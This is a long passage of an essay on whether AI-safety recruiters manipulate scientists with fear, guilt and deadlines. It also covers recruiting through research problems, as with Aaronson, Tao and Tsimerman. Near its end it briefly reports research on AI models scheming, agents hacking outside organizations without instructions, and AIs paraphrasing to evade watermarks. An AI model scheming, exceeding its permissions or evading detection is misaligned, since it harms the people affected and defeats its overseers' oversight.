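Other theorists treat manipulation as trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, pictures belief, desire and emotion as levers inside a person, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous of a faithful wife. Noggle defines the ideal setting as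 the one the manipulator believes is ideal. He compares this with lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes the statement.

Anne Barnhill's definition is close to Noggle's, but she adds that the faults a manipulator induces are typically not in the target's self-interest. Exaggerated guilt that makes Haddad lose her research programme easily fits this definition. It may not fit if the target is a student who ends up in a better-paid and more interesting job.

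A third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The doctor hasn't deceived him, and he could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. Most philosophers who write about pressure say only that some manipulation works this way. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle recently answered that both induce mistakes, since a person under pressure does something she herself thinks is not the best choice. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, suspects that no definition will work.

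### The email to Haddad under each account

| Sentence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stakes: at least a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone | No, since she can examine the claim | Only if the sender doesn't believe it | No |
| Duty: she ought to move her group onto alignment | No, since she can dispute it | Only if the sender doesn't believe it | Slight, unless the sender has power over her |
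| Blame: she is helping to bring it about, and knows it | Only on loose versions, if guilt displaces thought | Yes, if the sender doubts that she knew | Yes |
| Time: no waiting while she reads, answer by Friday | Yes on loose versions, since she can't check the reasons | Yes, if the deadline is invented | Yes, unless the deadline is real |

A sincere statement of the stakes passes every test in the table. It is less clearly innocent if the sender believes the figure but uses it only because it gets replies, and would have used a false one just as readily. On Noggle's 1996 account, this sender isn't manipulating anyone, because he isn't trying to lead Haddad astray. On Gorin's definition he might be, because he chose the message for its effect and not because it gives her a good reason. Claudia Mills expressed this worry when she wrote that for a manipulator a bad reason "can work as well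 as, or better than, a good one". A recruiting group that tests which messages get the most sign-ups should worry about this even if every message is true.

The accounts diverge most over the words "and you know it". If the sender thinks Haddad knew, he may be unjust to her, but he is not manipulating her by Noggle's standard. If he thinks the idea had never crossed her mind and added the words to make her squirm, he is manipulating her. He probably never thought about it; he was angry and the sentence sounded right. Marcia Baron argues that this can still be manipulation, because a person manipulates if they aim to get someone to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of the aim. I expect most scientists who complain about guilt-tripping have something like Baron's manipulator in mind, since few of them suppose that the recruiter is a liar.

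Whether the guilt is manipulative may also depend on whether Haddad is doing something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulation if the plan is seriously immoral. So before a recruiter can defend the accusation by saying that guilt is a proper response to wrongdoing, he has to show that making models cheaper to train is wrong, which Haddad disputes.

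Whether the deadline is justified depends on facts the sender has left out. If a grant competition closes on Friday, he is reporting a real constraint and should say so. If he made Friday up, he is deceiving her as well as pressuring her. If he thinks the arguments are so plainly correct that reading them would waste her time, he isn't manipulating her on Noggle's account, but he is still asking a scientist to take the most important premise on trust.

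Barnhill thinks that in cases like this it often matters less to agree on a definition than to find the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. Haddad can do this without any theory, by replying that the sender has no idea what she knew and that she needs a month.

### How wrong is it?

Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation is as bad as its reputation suggests. She argues that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with their autonomy, because a manipulated person still makes her own choice. She adds that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through manipulation. Defenders of autonomy reply that even when someone makes her own choice, false beliefs leave her less able to achieve her ends.

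Buss's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a recruiter does wrong by being charming, but it defends the email less well. People who are courting each other roughly know what is going on, and many of them enjoy it. Haddad didn't agree to anything like that by opening a message from someone she met at a conference.

Suppose Haddad gives in, moves her group onto alignment and is happy there five years later. Few philosophers think this would show that the recruiter acted rightly, because few think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Massimo Renzo's explanation suits recruitment particularly well. He thinks that getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason, is manipulation. If alignment is the best use of Haddad's skills, a recruiter who shames her into it has still prevented her from responding to the facts that make it so.

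### When fear and guilt fit the facts

An appeal may still stir its reader's emotions. Noggle imagines someone describing starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail, so that the listener will feel sad enough to give the children's suffering its proper weight. He thinks this is plainly not manipulation. A recruiter could defend a vivid description of extinction in the same way. Haddad may read "one in ten" and feel nothing, as people often do with numbers, and asking her to picture the outcome could bring her feelings closer to what she already believes.

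Fear is fitting for someone who wants people to survive and thinks they may not. Guilt is fitting only if the person is also at fault. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry when only regret is called for. If Haddad has only just learned that cheaper training may be dangerous, she might fittingly regret her part in it. A recruiter who pushes her from regret into guilt is, like Paul, encouraging an emotion that the situation doesn't call for.

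An emotion can also be reasonable but influence a decision it has no bearing on. In Noggle's example, Jack reminds his partner Jill that she may lose her job while they are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. A recruiter would do the same if he knew that Haddad's mother had just died and chose that week to talk about everyone losing their families.

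One rough test is whether the feeling would change if the facts did. If Haddad discovered that the figure should have been 1%, fear based on the evidence would shrink. Fear that had replaced the evidence would persist, and she might start looking for new reasons to justify it. Even well-founded fear is only a reason to think the question deserves attention, not that her group would be any use.

The test leaves open how frightened a person ought to be of a 10% risk. Noggle admits that there is no agreed procedure for deciding which emotion a situation calls for, and reasonable people often differ. But asking whether an emotion fits is different from asking whether it is useful. One passage in *A request to keep pessimistic AI posts actionable*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks emotions by what they get people to do. It places despair and resignation near the bottom, and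 anger, moral outrage and a sense of betrayal higher because they rally people. That may be correct as psychology, but a recruiter who chose outrage for that reason alone, without asking whether anyone had betrayed Haddad, would be treating her feelings only as a means of getting her to act.

### What epistemic respect asks of a recruiter

A sincere recruiter can pass Noggle's test and still behave badly. Noggle says that someone who offers honest counsel may be pushy or cruel, or may fail to respect the other person's right to reject it. Epistemic respect rules out these faults too. In practice, a recruiter shows it by stating the uncertainty, giving the best counterarguments, allowing time to decide and accepting a refusal.

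If the sender's one in ten is a guess, he should say so rather than just add "I think", and he should mention that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. He also has to choose how to word the number. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. "A nine in ten chance that AI doesn't kill everyone" likewise sounds better than the sentence Haddad got. Some people argue that since every speaker must choose some wording, choosing the more effective one can't be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a packed underground train can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The recruiter can give both versions of the number.

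Expecting Haddad's correspondent to include counterarguments is harder to justify, because nobody expects a cancer charity to include the case for giving elsewhere. But he is asking her to change her field, which is a bigger request than a donation. He has probably spent years with these arguments and knows where they are weakest. If he believes the most serious doubt is whether academic alignment research helps at all, and he leaves it out because it might put her off, he is manipulating her even on Noggle's lenient account. One honest paragraph about the objection that worries him most would be enough.

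A recruiter can say that time matters and still give people time to decide. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked readers to donate to a political campaign and said that money given in the first 24 hours would do about 20% more good, because it would help generate positive press. He added that he didn't want to rush anyone, and that readers who couldn't yet assess the case on their own terms should take their time. He also told those who might want to work in government to read about the possible harm to their careers before giving. His readers were told how much a delay would matter and could decide whether to wait anyway, whereas "Tell me by Friday" gives Haddad a deadline and no way to weigh it.

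A recruiter must also accept a no. If he keeps giving a scientist sound reasons after she has asked him to stop, he isn't manipulating her, but he is still trying too hard to run her life. He doesn't have to pretend to agree with her, and he can write again if important new evidence appears, but he can't tell her colleagues that she doesn't care whether people live.

An email that met these conditions might read: "I think there is at least a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, though most people in your field would say less. I'm hiring, and I think you should consider moving part of your group onto alignment. My biggest doubt is whether university groups can do much without access to frontier models. If you'd like to look into it, take as long as you need, and if the answer is no I won't keep asking." Haddad may well delete it, but it states the danger as plainly as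 the original did and includes a modest claim of duty.

### Supervisors and funders

A sentence that is harmless from a stranger can be oppressive from a supervisor. When Haddad reads a stranger's claim that "you ought to move your group onto alignment", she can ignore it. When she tells her first-year student "you ought to work on alignment", the student has to think about references, authorship and the next four years. Much like the patient with the disapproving doctor, the student may agree without being convinced, and Haddad may sincerely believe that she has persuaded her.

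The philosopher Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong because its terms of social exchange are unfair. What is fair depends on the relationship, so her account helps with unequal cases. A supervisor owes a student advice about what is worth working on, so Haddad would fail her student if she hid her fears about AI. But it would be unfair for Haddad to help with a thesis only if the student shared those fears. Telling the student to "feel free to disagree" isn't enough. Haddad could offer a second project on another topic and give it as much attention as she would have given the first.

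A funder is in a different position because it has to choose what to fund. If a foundation announces that it funds only alignment research, applicants who dislike that condition can look elsewhere. But if applicants come to think they must also profess a high probability of extinction, some will say 30% when they believe 3%. The foundation then learns nothing from their answers, and other scientists may mistake those answers for independent evidence. Many of the private donors who support alignment research have ties to effective altruism, so an applicant may have few other places to go. A funder can reduce the problem by judging the proposal without asking about the applicant's beliefs, or by visibly funding some people who think the risk is small.

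The recruiter can also have less power than the person recruited. Greenspan notes that people often recommend manipulation to those who can't act openly to get what they want, and a junior safety researcher writing to a famous professor has little else to bargain with. Haddad can shrug off his blame more easily than a department head's, so it threatens her less, but that doesn't make it any more accurate.

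### How the arguments affected people who accepted them

Some of the most detailed worries about moral urgency come from people who share it. Anna Salamon helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit whose workshops led a fair number of participants towards careers in alignment. Her *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020) drew on twelve years of conversations with what she called "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take the prospect of transformative AI seriously. She guessed that this process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

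Her examples are mostly small. People wondered whether they could ever again buy a hot cocoa, now that there was something important to do with the money. They went to the beach because avoiding burnout was on their to-do list, and found that they had forgotten how to enjoy it. Others asked whether honesty still mattered, given what was at stake. Some decided to defer to a more or less random person at a safety organization about their careers, assuming that this person knew better than they did.

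A recruiter who cares about epistemic respect should fear that last reaction most, and could produce it without manipulating anyone. Salamon thinks that people arrive with habits that protect them from nonsense, such as dismissing what sounds absurd or saying "I don't know" when they have little solid evidence. These habits also get in the way of thinking about AI risk, so someone who sincerely tries to help a person think about it can end up disabling the habits. The person may then be worse at detecting the next false claim. She judged that her own organization had done a significant but not overwhelming amount of this damage.

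Several commenters on Salamon's post described their own experiences. One, rosehadshar, recalled that a partner's enthusiastic arguments for effective altruism seemed to leave a choice between accepting ugly conclusions and admitting defeat. It didn't occur to rosehadshar that they could say "I don't know why I'm still unhappy with this" and not change their mind yet. They worked dutifully in a job they disliked until a D. H. Lawrence novel broke the spell. They later returned to working on the long-term future because they found that improving the world was part of what they wanted anyway.

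Others disagreed about the cause of these disruptions or how much harm they had done. Kaj Sotala had experienced most of the disruptions on Salamon's list but traced them to older feelings of guilt and worthlessness, for which the arguments provided new evidence. Sotala suspected that people with such feelings are also unusually drawn to the movement. As a student, Ben Pace had opened meetings with friends by listing ten or fifteen topics and trying to rank them by usefulness, which wore people out. Yet Pace called these problems transitional and the overall effect on his life strongly positive. The people who talked to Salamon or commented on her post were mostly still in or near the movement, so we can't tell from their stories how common the harm is. Still, the stories show that a claim of duty can reach someone who already feels worthless, and a recruiter writing to a stranger has no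 way of knowing whether that person does.

Two years later, Salamon (2022) argued in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that what people should change depends on how long the emergency lasts and how well they know what to do about it. Skipping sleep makes sense for someone trying to get as much done as possible in five hours, but not in a year. People who don't know which actions will help should mostly protect their general abilities, because they can't tell what they will need. She thought the period of greatest danger from AI might come within a couple of years or after more than thirty, and that nobody had an accurate understanding of how to make AI safe.

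Forecasts have shortened since then, and someone who shares Christiano's fears about the coming year may think the first half of Salamon's argument is out of date. But Salamon said her conclusion rested more on the poor maps than on the timing. If she is right about the maps, a recruiter can't justify "decide by Friday" by saying "this is an emergency". A month of reading would let Haddad find out whether she has anything to contribute.

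A reader who reviewed the post observed that the word "emergency" is attractive because every move in an emergency seems forced, so nobody has to take responsibility for difficult trade-offs. The reviewer added that anyone who convinces others that their issue is an emergency can get a great deal of effort from them at once. People therefore have a reason to use the word whether or not it is accurate, and Haddad has a reason to discount it.

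Soares, who urges people to speak bluntly about extinction, is also one of the movement's best-known critics of guilt. In "Replacing Guilt", a mid-2010s essay series, he argued that guilt works best as a threat that a person never has to carry out, and that someone who feels guilty all the time suffers without getting the benefit. He advised readers to ask what they care about and what would follow from each choice, rather than do things merely because they "should". He also told them not to let their mood track the state of the world. A commenter on *Musk's non-missing mood* cited this advice against the idea that people who worry about AI ought to be constantly grim.

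Soares's series is about how people treat themselves, so it isn't strictly an argument against guilt-tripping others. It is more compatible with his later essay on courage than it might seem. He wants speakers to say how bad things are and listeners to act because they care. A recruiter who followed both pieces of advice would keep the first sentence of the email to Haddad and drop the accusation.

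### Do the stakes license manipulation?

A recruiter might grant all of this and say that it doesn't matter, because everyone may die. The argument has a reasonable starting point. Suppose Tonya, a captured terrorist, has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an FBI interrogator, can find it only by manipulating her. Few people think he should let the bomb go off. On a common view, manipulation is always wrong to some degree, but other considerations can outweigh that wrong. If saving one city is enough to outweigh it, then surely saving eight billion people is too. On this argument, a recruiter who won't exaggerate a little to Haddad cares more about avoiding wrongdoing than about her life or anyone else's.

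Irving knows that the bomb exists and that learning its location will let him stop it. Tonya put it there, and he has already tried giving her reasons. The recruiter, by contrast, has a disputed forecast and a guess about what Haddad's group could do, and he hasn't yet sent Haddad an honest email. Even Irving ought to avoid manipulating Tonya if he can get the location some other way.

Irving and the recruiter also want different things. Irving wants a location, which is just as useful to him however he gets it. The recruiter needs years of good judgment from Haddad about which results to believe and which safety methods only appear to work. If he gets her to join by teaching her to act on frightening claims without checking them, he has damaged the judgment he was recruiting her for.

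A more careful defender would ask only for small exaggerations, such as rounding 6% up to 10%, because they would wrong Haddad only slightly and could do enormous good. But higher stakes magnify the harm from failure as well as the benefit from success. Suppose, for illustration, that the exaggeration makes Haddad one percentage point more likely to join, for an expected gain of 0.01 recruits. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance that people find out, and that if they do, each of 100 colleagues becomes a tenth of a percentage point less likely to join. The expected loss is 0.2 × 100 × 0.001, or 0.02 recruits, which is twice the gain however many lives each recruit saves. With a small enough chance of discovery, the exaggeration would bring in more recruits than it lost, so the example doesn't prove that honesty always works better. But we can't determine from the size of the catastrophe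 whether manipulation helps to prevent it.

If the recruiter may manipulate Haddad, so may everyone else who sincerely fears a catastrophe. Some people think AI could save billions of lives and that the safety movement may delay it. Others, such as the investor Peter Thiel, worry that governments will use existential risk as an excuse to seize totalitarian power. An employee of a frontier AI company may believe the world is doomed unless that company stays ahead. If they all manipulate Haddad, she will hear only exaggerations, and the side with the most skilful manipulators will win whether or not it is right.

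The recruiter may answer that only people who are right have the licence. Nobody can follow that rule, because everyone involved thinks they are right. Noggle ties his definition to the speaker's own beliefs partly for a related reason, which is that it makes little sense to forbid something if people can't tell when they are doing it.

The recruiter may also be mistaken about the danger or the remedy. If he persuades Haddad with reasons, she has a chance to notice that his favourite research agenda can't work, or that her own field offers a better approach. A scientist who joined out of guilt is less likely to raise such an objection, because doing so would feel like looking for an excuse. High stakes make this kind of checking more valuable, since a field whose recruits can't comfortably question its plans can end up with many people working on its mistakes.

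Salamon (2025), in *Ethical Design Patterns*, argues more generally against letting "don't die" override other moral rules. She concedes that this might sometimes be the best course but thinks it has large downsides. Her main example is the rule against enabling totalitarianism. If the safety movement ignores that rule, people who care about it will become opponents, and some will attack good arguments about AI along with bad ones. Members who care about the rule will work with less energy and think less clearly. People who want power for other reasons may join and use the cause as cover. She says she could write the same list for other rules, and honesty seems an obvious candidate.

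She also believes that attempts to pressure or manipulate people, whether one relative or a large part of the public, may well backfire, though she offers this as an observation, without measurements. One reader commented that rhetorical techniques like those that helped pass laws against genetically modified food, despite a lack of clear scientific evidence of harm, were more likely to work than new ethical principles, but assumed that everyone present would be very reluctant to use them. If the reader is right, critics of manipulation can't rely on it failing and must be willing to say that it would be wrong in some cases where it would succeed.

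Salamon proposes looking for rules that let people honour two values at once. Jewish law, for instance, permits someone to break the Sabbath and many other rules to save a life. The exception is public and has limits, so people aren't left wondering whether the Sabbath still counts. Recruiters could adopt a similar rule. The danger might entitle them to write to strangers, be blunter than is polite and press hard for a hearing, but not to press for an answer or slant the facts.

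A licence to mislead could not be public in the same way. If AI safety organizations announced that they would exaggerate to scientists whenever enough lives were at stake, Haddad would have to discount everything they told her about the risk of extinction, including their sincere estimates. They could keep the policy secret, but many people in the field would have to know about it, and some would eventually resign and write about why. Haddad could not then tell which of the organizations' earlier warnings had been honest, and they would have to persuade her again when she had less reason to listen.

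## The case for recruiting with research problems instead

The safety researcher could also have written to Professor Haddad about a research question. Groups like hers often cut costs by training a small model to imitate a large one, and he could have asked whether the small model keeps the large one's safety training. She would know how to start on that, and she might become interested before she had any view about extinction. Advocates of recruiting through research would offer scientists good questions like this and let them decide for themselves whether they have a duty to answer them.

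### How Scott Aaronson came to alignment

The best-documented example is Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had spent most of his career on quantum computing. Aaronson wrote in *OpenAI!* (2022) that he had known since about 2005 of the people worried about AI risk and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he calls their "leader and prophet". Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was urging people to drop everything else and work on what he considered the biggest issue facing humanity. Aaronson read him and shared many of his readers, but kept his distance from the subject for about fifteen years.

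He never thought very powerful AI was impossible, but he objected that people knew too little about future systems to do anything useful about them yet. In a 2023 interview with the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, he said that a scientist needs both an important problem and a way to make progress on it. Progress requires either a clear mathematical theory or data, because something external must be able to show researchers when they are wrong. For a long time alignment had neither, and arguments about what an arbitrarily powerful mind would do reminded him of theology.

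Then some readers asked on his blog what it would take to get him to work on alignment. As he recalled it for Filan, one asked how to get him to stop "wasting" his life on quantum computing. He treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and answered that money wasn't the main thing. He would need a technical question that interested him, perhaps a small one, where he had an unusual angle and some chance of finding the answer. He added that he had "an absolutely terrible track record" of working on topics because he felt he should.

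Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, saw the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious. OpenAI then removed most of the practical obstacles. Aaronson could work mainly from Texas, where he had two young children and his wife was also a professor. He could spend 30% of his time on his quantum centre and his students, and he wouldn't have to teach, because OpenAI would pay his salary. The email to Haddad didn't offer any comparable practical arrangements.

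Aaronson's view of AI safety had also changed. After seeing GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's systems for generating text and images, he thought it was now prudent to worry about more general AI, and he could use these systems to test ideas. Paul Christiano, once his undergraduate student, had left quantum computing for alignment and begun to develop a mathematical theory of it. Aaronson also admitted that he had waited until he could justify the subject to potential critics. He thought this was a sound policy, since few research programmes survive decades of opposition from mainstream science, but he acknowledged that he might be biased in his own favour.

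Aaronson's story shows that a scientist can fully understand an appeal to duty and still not act on it for years. It is weaker evidence that moral appeals contribute nothing, since Aaronson named his conditions only because readers pressed him, and he already knew the arguments when Leike wrote. Yudkowsky's exhortations also worked better on other people. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent alignment researchers credit his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping them decide to join the field. And one case can't separate the effect of a good question from the effects of new evidence, a generous offer and the example of a brilliant former student.

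Two years later, Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* (2024) that avoiding the subject for so long now seemed "a huge mistake". That supports Yudkowsky's claim that the subject deserved attention, though it doesn't show what Aaronson could usefully have done about it in 2007. In a comment below the post, he listed three possible motives for his work, any one of which he thought was enough: near-term misuse of AI, long-term existential risk, and scientific curiosity.

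### What he found to work on

OpenAI was keen on IP = PSPACE, a theorem from 1990. It shows that a questioner with little computing power can get reliable answers from an all-powerful but untrustworthy source, at least about certain mathematical questions. For example, an alien that played perfect chess could convince us that White has a forced win, and we would only have to do small computations during the exchange. If the claim were false, the alien's answers would almost certainly fail our checks. OpenAI hoped that people could one day question a superhuman AI in the same way. Aaronson told Filan that he never got beyond the analogy, because the proof starts by turning the claim into mathematics, and he didn't know how to do that for "this AI loves humanity". When he reported progress on other projects to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever would ask again for a definition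 of goodness in terms of complexity theory.

The best known of those projects was a way to watermark text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability *p* and picks one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key assigns each candidate a random-looking number *r* between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the highest value of *r* to the power 1/*p*. Each word is still chosen with probability *p*, so the writing gets no worse. But the chosen words have unusually high values of *r*, and anyone with the key can detect this in a long enough text.

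OpenAI never deployed the scheme. As Aaronson reported in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), the company feared, among other things, that customers would leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind uses something very similar but has limited access to the detector. A student can also defeat the scheme by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program.

After more than three years, Aaronson still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do for alignment, though he had a collection of problems on which theory had helped or plausibly could. But Aaronson, who joined because he wanted a good question, has stayed. His one-year leave became two, and Open Philanthropy then funded a group in Austin. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years. In his announcement, *Theoretical Computer Science for AI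 Alignment … and More* (2025), Aaronson invites people in alignment to bring the group their theoretical problems. He now looks for good questions to give to students.

### Terence Tao and other famous mathematicians

People worried about AI have long half-joked that someone should pay Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, ten million dollars to work on alignment. Colbourn (2023) seriously proposed this kind of offer in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*. He suggested offering $5 million for a year's work, by invitation only, to people such as winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The fellowship might start with a two-week retreat, and a university such as Tao's could receive an endowment to make up for his absence. Colbourn answered the objection that such people don't care about money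 by saying they could use it to found institutes or pay for other people's mathematics.

Yudkowsky doubted that money would recruit people like Tao. He said he would gladly pay Tao if Tao turned up wanting to work on the problem, but everyone he consulted had told him you can't pay people of that calibre to work on something that doesn't interest them. He also doubted that the money would buy good research. Mathematicians become famous in a field where others can quickly tell whether a result is right, and they may do less well where nobody can. The funders couldn't tell good alignment work from bad either.

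Precedents from business are mixed. Colbourn notes that Jim Simons recruited a top-level mathematics department for his hedge fund, Renaissance Technologies, and that Huawei hired four Fields medallists. But the medallists kept working on subjects close to their earlier research, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's first point.

Few attempts to recruit leading academics to AI safety are on record. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2022 that he had talked to Tao about safety and described it as more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis. Tao had good reason to take Hassabis seriously, but this appeal to importance did not lead him to change field. Hassabis may not have been asking him to move at once, though, because he was imagining a later moment when AI companies would pause and the world's best minds would gather to analyse their systems. A participant in an online discussion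 of such recruitment said that people had offered a few leading academics, mostly computer scientists, more than $500,000 a year, and that the academics often refused. The participant also warned that some would see such an offer as a bribe. Colbourn approached people and organizations who might have run his fellowship, but none took it up. There is no public sign that anyone has offered Tao the millions or brought him an alignment problem chosen to suit him.

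Another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, did move, and he gave the stakes as a reason. He won the medal in July 2026 and announced that he was leaving to work on safety at OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, he considers AI safety the most important question of our time, and he had co-written a paper the year before on futures in which AI kills most or all of humanity. His move counts against the view that top scientists respond only to puzzles.

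*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), a profile in Quanta Magazine, suggests that Tsimerman had other motives too. He loves solving hard problems before anyone else, and he expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because the careers they would train for may not exist. He also thinks mathematicians can help prove that systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. So he had a grave worry, a problem that suited him and less reason to stay in academia. TOE, a podcast that interviewed him ten days after the award, described his departure from academia as temporary and said he was grieving even as he left. None of these accounts mentions a recruiter who talked him into leaving.

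### Lists of problems for theorists

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is trying to recruit through research on a larger scale. In August 2025 its chief scientist posted *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) on a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. He announced a £15 million fund called the Alignment Project and an invitation-only conference in London. He was looking for experts in complexity theory, the mathematics of how models learn, and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety.

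*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* recounts a keynote in which Irving described two worlds we might be living in. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem, with the AI as the opponent. In "Basinland", it is a navigation problem, and researchers need to steer training towards regions where good behaviour is stable. He said nobody knows which one we live in. That uncertainty should appeal to newcomers who like open questions, but it also means that anyone listing research problems is partly guessing which ones will matter.

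An earlier attempt to recruit this way had disappointing results. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion from 2026, one participant recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had presented alignment as a mathematics problem in about 2012 to 2014 and tried to divide it into attractive problems. The institute later mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time. Another participant asked whether such problems had ever attracted anyone who would have ignored the general arguments, or had produced obviously useful work, and nobody offered a clear success. A working mathematician who had tried some of the problems agreed with a complaint that many were too vague or too hard.

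One mathematician in the discussion had just released Math for AI Safety, a collection of more than a hundred pages of open problems in eight research areas, which Claude and GPT had generated. AI may also make such lists less useful for recruiting. Aaronson remarked in 2024 that problems of the form "formalize X" are "a dime a dozen", while good, already formalized conjectures are much rarer. Those conjectures are the easiest problems to give a mathematician who knows nothing about alignment. But AI systems began proving increasingly sophisticated results early in 2026, as Quanta Magazine reports, so a mathematician might also expect a machine to solve those problems first. Deciding what to formalize may remain human work for longer, but it requires a much better understanding of why the problem matters.

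The discussion began with a mathematician whose colleagues had stared in disbelief the year before when they heard the argument that AI might kill everyone. Now they asked, "So what should I do now?", and the mathematician had no good answer. The mathematician had stated their own view when the subject came up and recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and this had convinced about twenty people they knew personally that the chance of doom was above 5%. The mathematician thought this might have worked only because those people already trusted them. These colleagues heard a frank statement of the stakes first, and that made them want problems to work on.

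Some organizations already have more interested people than they can use. A physicist-mathematician who was leaving academia for safety work reported that the learning theory team at Resolution, a new research organization, had stopped taking applications because it had received too many. Recruiting more theorists for that team, whether with research problems or appeals to duty, would add to the surplus of applicants.

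### An opportunity or an obligation

A recruiter can mention the stakes but present safety work as an opportunity rather than a duty. Effective altruists have argued about the same choice in charity. In a 1972 essay, Peter Singer compared people who don't help distant strangers to someone who lets a child drown in a shallow pond to keep their clothes clean. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, wrote in a 2013 blog post, "Excited Altruism", that he wanted to do as much good as possible because the prospect excited him, not mainly because he felt obliged to.

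Suppose the safety researcher tells Haddad, "You're one of the few people who could answer this question, and the answer might help keep everyone alive." If she says no, she passes up a chance to do good. If he instead tells her she ought to answer it, saying no means either doing wrong or disputing the claim, so she has a reason to defend herself. People like Aaronson, who work badly on what they feel they should do, would probably respond better to the first version.

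Singer's followers can object that calling the work an opportunity misdescribes Haddad's situation. Nobody would call saving a drowning child an exciting opportunity, and if Haddad is in a similar position to the passer-by at the pond, she should know that she isn't free to walk on. But it's much less clear that she can save anyone, and a recruiter who is unsure whether she has a duty describes his view more accurately by calling the work an opportunity. If he is sure she has one, he should say so and give his reasons. Talk of opportunity can also pressure people, for example when a recruiter describes a once-in-a-lifetime chance with a deadline a few days away.

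Excitement may also run out when the work gets dull. Aaronson's case is somewhat reassuring. In 2024 he planned to spend his remaining months at OpenAI getting the watermark deployed, which has more to do with office politics than complexity theory, though by then he had reasons besides curiosity.

### Whether conviction selects worse judges of evidence

A moral appeal may attract the wrong people. If those who join are the ones most easily convinced that AI could cause extinction, people inclined to see danger will be judging the evidence for it.

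In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts fifty years earlier to teach language to apes. Many of the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and interpreted what may have been imitation as sentences. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues warn that safety researchers' genuine concern may make them "naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". They add that a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers reporting such behaviour. They take the risk seriously and want better evidence about it.

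The history of ape research also includes a counterexample. Herbert Terrace set out to show that a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could form sentences, but after reviewing the videotapes he concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts. He was able to reject the result he had wanted because he had recordings to check. Summerfield and colleagues give a reason to expect bias, but they did not compare researchers who joined out of conviction with those who joined out of curiosity.

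Curious recruits have biases too. A complexity theorist would naturally like alignment to need complexity theory, and so would many safety researchers. When Aaronson met some of these researchers in 2022, they were more enthusiastic about his field's theorems than he was. The evidence about rogue behaviour has also grown since the comparison with apes appeared. BetaKit reported that by the time Tsimerman announced his move, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside organizations without explicit instructions. The break-ins were real, though researchers can still over-interpret why the agents carried them out.

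The selection argument therefore applies more to some moral appeals than to others. An email with a Friday deadline for replying favours people who commit without checking, whereas a recruiter who states the stakes and asks for objections should attract more people who can raise them.

### Whether the recruits work on what matters

Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment have told him that they care about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, and much less about stopping undergraduates from cheating on term papers. He answers that watermarking raises the general question of whether people can mark an AI so that its output always remains recognizable. He also told Filan that researchers should begin with problems that are "more annoying than existential", because they have a better chance of solving them. He compared this to work on P versus NP, the question of whether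 every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Researchers have solved many smaller problems that seem necessary for reaching any answer, without knowing how much work remains.

This defence assumes that dangerous abilities develop gradually. Aaronson expects clumsy deception to come before skilful deception, so that people can practise on the clumsy kind. He agrees that we would probably be doomed if AI went in one step from harmless to secretly plotting against us. Even if he is right about gradual progress, solving a present-day problem doesn't always help with future ones. For example, a watermark helps when the company that runs a model wants people to recognize the model's text, but it helps much less against an AI that is trying to hide and can paraphrase what it writes.

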